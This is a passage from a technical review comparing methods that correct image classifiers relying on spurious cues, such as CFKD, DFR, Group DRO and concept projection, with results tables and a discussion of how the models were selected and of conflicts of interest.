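An explanation-based method had the best average group accuracy in eight of the nine rows, and in six of those it was CFKD. The results for worst-group accuracy are less clear. Projection and Group DRO were each more accurate than the other in four rows, and they tied on the follicles. CFKD's lead over the sensitivity penalty shrinks to three points, and without the two synthetic Squares versions the penalty is slightly ahead, at 58.6% to 57.8%.

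### Where counterfactuals won and where they failed

In the Squares images, the class depends on the brightness of a small red square, and the spurious concept is the brightness of the background. The network trained on the symmetric version relied almost entirely on the background. DFR barely changed this, raising average group accuracy from 51.1% to 52.1%. Group DRO reached 61.3%, getting about half of the minority images right but losing accuracy on the majority groups. Projection (78.6%) and the sensitivity penalty (79.6%) largely avoided that loss, and CFKD reached 94.5%.

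DFR's poor result here is more likely due to its data than to retraining only the last layer. DFR had 32 images, while CFKD had a large number of new ones on which the network was wrong. Delzer and Bender suggest that retraining only the last layer contributed to DFR's result, because earlier layers may separate the two kinds of brightness better. But they retrained only the last layer for CFKD as well, so that layer must have received enough information to solve the task.

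On asymmetric Camelyon17, average group accuracy was 81.8% with DFR, 81.5% with projection and 81.0% with Group DRO. These scores are too close to rank, since each comes from a single network, but all three methods gained about six points. CFKD left the average unchanged at 75.4% and lowered the worst group's accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. On the symmetric version, which has the same kind of tissue image and the same colour cast, CFKD gained 23 points and DFR only eight. So even someone who knows the spurious concept can't easily predict which correction will work.

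### Scores with labels from SpRAy

Group labels are rarely available in practice. SpRAy could produce usable labels for only five of the nine versions, because it works poorly on complex concepts and tiny groups. The table shows average group accuracy first with the correct labels and then with SpRAy's. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so it has one score.

| Data | DFR | Group DRO | Projection | Sensitivity penalty | CFKD |
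|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 | 83.9 |

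The sensitivity penalty dropped the most, losing at least 11 points on the watermarked portraits and the follicles. On the follicles, it ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, the gains of the three best methods shrank from six points to two or less.

The Squares rows also indicate roughly how much chance affects these scores. SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect, so using them should hardly have changed the results. Yet projection lost nine points on the asymmetric version, and the penalty gained seven on the symmetric one. A gap of that size between two methods in the study may therefore be due to chance.

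### Choosing a model with two validation images

Much of this variation probably comes from how Delzer and Bender chose the final models. Projection requires a choice of layer, class, type of CAV and way of pooling the activations, which gives more than a hundred combinations. The sensitivity penalty adds further settings, including a strength that they varied from 0.1 to ten million. For both methods, they kept the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two images, a single image changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over four groups by 12.5.

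Suppose ten settings produce good models, which classify 80% of minority images correctly, and a hundred produce mediocre ones, which classify 50% correctly. A symmetric version has four minority validation images. A good model gets all four right with probability $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$, and a mediocre one with probability $0.5^4 \approx 0.06$. On average, about four good models and six mediocre ones get a perfect score. If the models do equally well on the majority groups, the selected model is more likely to be mediocre than good.

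In the study, the validation images did not always select the model that did best on the test images. For asymmetric CelebA Blond, a projection after layer 1 did best on the validation images, but a projection after layer 6 did best on the test images. When the sensitivity penalty used SpRAy's labels for the watermarked portraits, the selected model scored 57.0%, but the model ranked twelfth on the validation images would have done about as well as the best one trained with correct labels. The follicles had more validation images, but selection failed there too. The chosen projection scored 76.6%, while the same settings with a pattern CAV would have scored 81.1%.

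DFR and Group DRO had few settings to choose from, and CFKD used feedback accuracy to choose its settings. Poor choices of settings therefore mainly affected projection and the sensitivity penalty, and probably made their scores too low. This makes their lead over Group DRO, which had the same labels and images, harder to dismiss. The penalty beat Group DRO in eight of nine rows. In the four Squares and watermark rows, its lead was 12 to 18 points, more than the swings on Squares. For gender and follicle size, the lead was at most 1.5 points, which is too small to be meaningful. The penalty's advantage is thus clearest for simple cues that researchers added themselves.

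Even that lead may be somewhat inflated, because Delzer and Bender applied Group DRO to networks that had already been trained in the ordinary way, while researchers normally use it from the start of training. Most of these networks had memorised the training images, which leaves Group DRO little to correct.

### The teacher's extra data

CFKD had an advantage over the other methods because its teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, in which the rare groups were as large as the common ones. Delzer and Bender used this network in place of a human expert. A hospital that had balanced data could use it for DFR instead. The comparison is fair only if a person could judge the generated images about as well as the network did.

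For the squares, a person can judge in place of the trained teacher. Bender and colleagues found this with a weaker bias, equivalent to 80% and 20% instead of 98% and 2%. Bender, Kunz and colleagues repeated the test at 98%, judging whole concept directions themselves. CFKD then closed 80.1% of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100%, while projection and the sensitivity penalty each closed 56.2%. On the blond portraits, CFKD with human judgements closed 20.9% of the gap, compared with 6.6% for the penalty, based on its score in Delzer and Bender's symmetric version. CFKD's lead on these two datasets therefore doesn't depend on the trained teacher, although here it used a dictionary built from labelled concepts. The tissue and follicle scores do depend on the teacher, and judging those images takes an expert.

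CFKD also had a generator, which might have helped by supplying more varied images. Bender and colleagues checked this by using the same kind of diffusion model to vary the training images without feedback from a teacher. This made no difference on symmetric Blond, symmetric Camelyon17 or the follicles, and added about four points on symmetric Squares. On the watermarked portraits, it raised accuracy from 51.3% to 63.1%, which is higher than DFR or Group DRO achieved but below CFKD's 79.6%. Some of CFKD's gain on watermarks may therefore come from more varied images rather than from explanations.

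### Reweighting without new images

DFR ranked low more because of the data it received than because of the method. Delzer and Bender had DFR reuse training images so that every correction had the same images, and in eight of the nine versions it had only 32 of them. On the follicles, it had 372 and came second with 82.7%, behind CFKD's 83.9%. The test set is so small that one or two images in the smaller groups could account for the difference.

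The 2025 paper by Bender and colleagues, of which Delzer was a co-author, shows how much DFR's score can vary. It reports results for the follicles and for the symmetric versions of the other four datasets. The scores for CFKD, Group DRO and projection are identical to those in the later study, but DFR's differ on four of the five:

| Data | DFR, 2025 paper | DFR, 2026 study | CFKD, both |
|---|---|---|---|
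| Squares | 52.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 53.0 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Blond | 77.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 71.9 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 73.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

With the 2025 score, DFR would have beaten both projection and the sensitivity penalty on the blond portraits. CFKD beats DFR with either score, but on the portraits and the follicles the smaller of the two gaps is under two points. The study shows that DFR achieves little when its only balanced data are a few images the network has memorised, but it leaves open whether explanation-based methods would beat DFR if DFR had a few hundred new images per group.

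### A developer among the authors

Bender developed CFKD and the SCE generator, and the study ran CFKD with settings that closely follow its developers' code. Those settings may suit these five datasets especially well, since Bender and colleagues had already used them all. The two papers also appear to share the same runs, because their scores are identical, so the study can't count as a second confirmation of the 2025 results.

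The paper adds the asymmetric versions and the tests with SpRAy's labels. It also reports CFKD's failure on asymmetric Camelyon17 at length, which makes selective reporting less likely. The finding that projection and the sensitivity penalty beat Group DRO on simple cues doesn't involve CFKD, so the conflict of interest affects it less. People who did not develop CFKD need to test whether it ranks first.

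### Larger models and other teams

CFKD's lead shrinks when the network starts with better features. Bender and colleagues repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 test with UNI, a large model pretrained on pathology images. The table gives average group accuracy.

| Network | Uncorrected | DFR | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 55.3 | 71.9 | 78.7 |
| UNI, fine-tuned | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
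| UNI, frozen, with a linear classifier | 70.6 | 73.6 | 75.2 |

CFKD still came first, but its lead over DFR fell from 6.8 points to 2.3 and 1.6. After correction, the small network was more accurate than either version of UNI, so using a bigger pretrained model could not replace the correction.

The effect of more data is less clear. On Squares and the watermarked portraits, Bender and colleagues found that DFR and the sensitivity penalty did badly with few images but improved faster than CFKD as the number grew. Both still did worse than CFKD at every dataset size tested.

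Projection fell to last place in a test where the spurious concept filled most of the picture. Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared the methods on telling crocodiles from lizards in NICO++, a photograph collection, with the background as the misleading cue. CFKD raised average group accuracy from 57% to 64%, closing 16.3% of the gap to 100%. The sensitivity penalty closed 10.7% of the gap, Group DRO closed 5.4%, and DFR closed none of it. Projection made the network worse, widening the gap by 5.0%. CFKD's teacher was again a network trained on unbiased data, and Bender was again one of the authors.

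Yang and colleagues, a separate group, found that projection did much more damage. They added a pattern to some of the training images of one ImageNet class. Projection reduced accuracy on that class's clean images from 81.3% to 8.3%, although overall accuracy fell by only 2.2 points. Accuracy on the class was 64.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 75.7% after the augmentative version of Class Artifact Compensation, and 81.3% after their own weight edit. In Delzer and Bender's study, projection improved average group accuracy in every row of the results table. They searched for the best layer for the projection and retrained the later layers after inserting it, which may have prevented such a large loss. Yang and colleagues had an interest in showing that projection did badly, because they were proposing a rival method, but Bareeva and colleagues had also seen large losses on clean images when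 they applied projection to every input.

Projection did much better against planted triggers. In Yang and colleagues' ImageNet test, which gave each method 20 images, projection cut the trigger's success rate from 87.2% to 8.1%. Fine-tuning on cleaned images cut it to 21.9%, and their own edit cut it to 0.1%. Projection would therefore have rated highly in a comparison that measured only cue removal.

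These tests don't cover the conditions in which group-label methods have done best, namely pretrained networks and hundreds of labelled minority images. Researchers working under those conditions often compare group-label methods with one another. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses pretrained image and language models on six datasets, including Waterbirds and celebrity portraits. Its baselines include Group DRO but none of the explanation-based corrections in Delzer and Bender's study. *$A^2$* (2026) compares DFR, on the same vision transformer, with a method that acts on the input image to keep the misleading cue out of the network's representation. Delzer and Bender note that large independent benchmarks have produced mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching the best corrections. To their knowledge, these benchmarks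 include neither CFKD nor the sensitivity penalty.

The division between methods that use explanations and methods that don't is also partly artificial. The study counts Group DRO as a method without an explanation, but it relies on one when its labels come from SpRAy. *UNMASK* (2026) takes this further for text classifiers by describing each shortcut it discovers as a logical rule that people can read. The rule can then serve as a group label for methods such as Group DRO or as a template for counterfactual examples.
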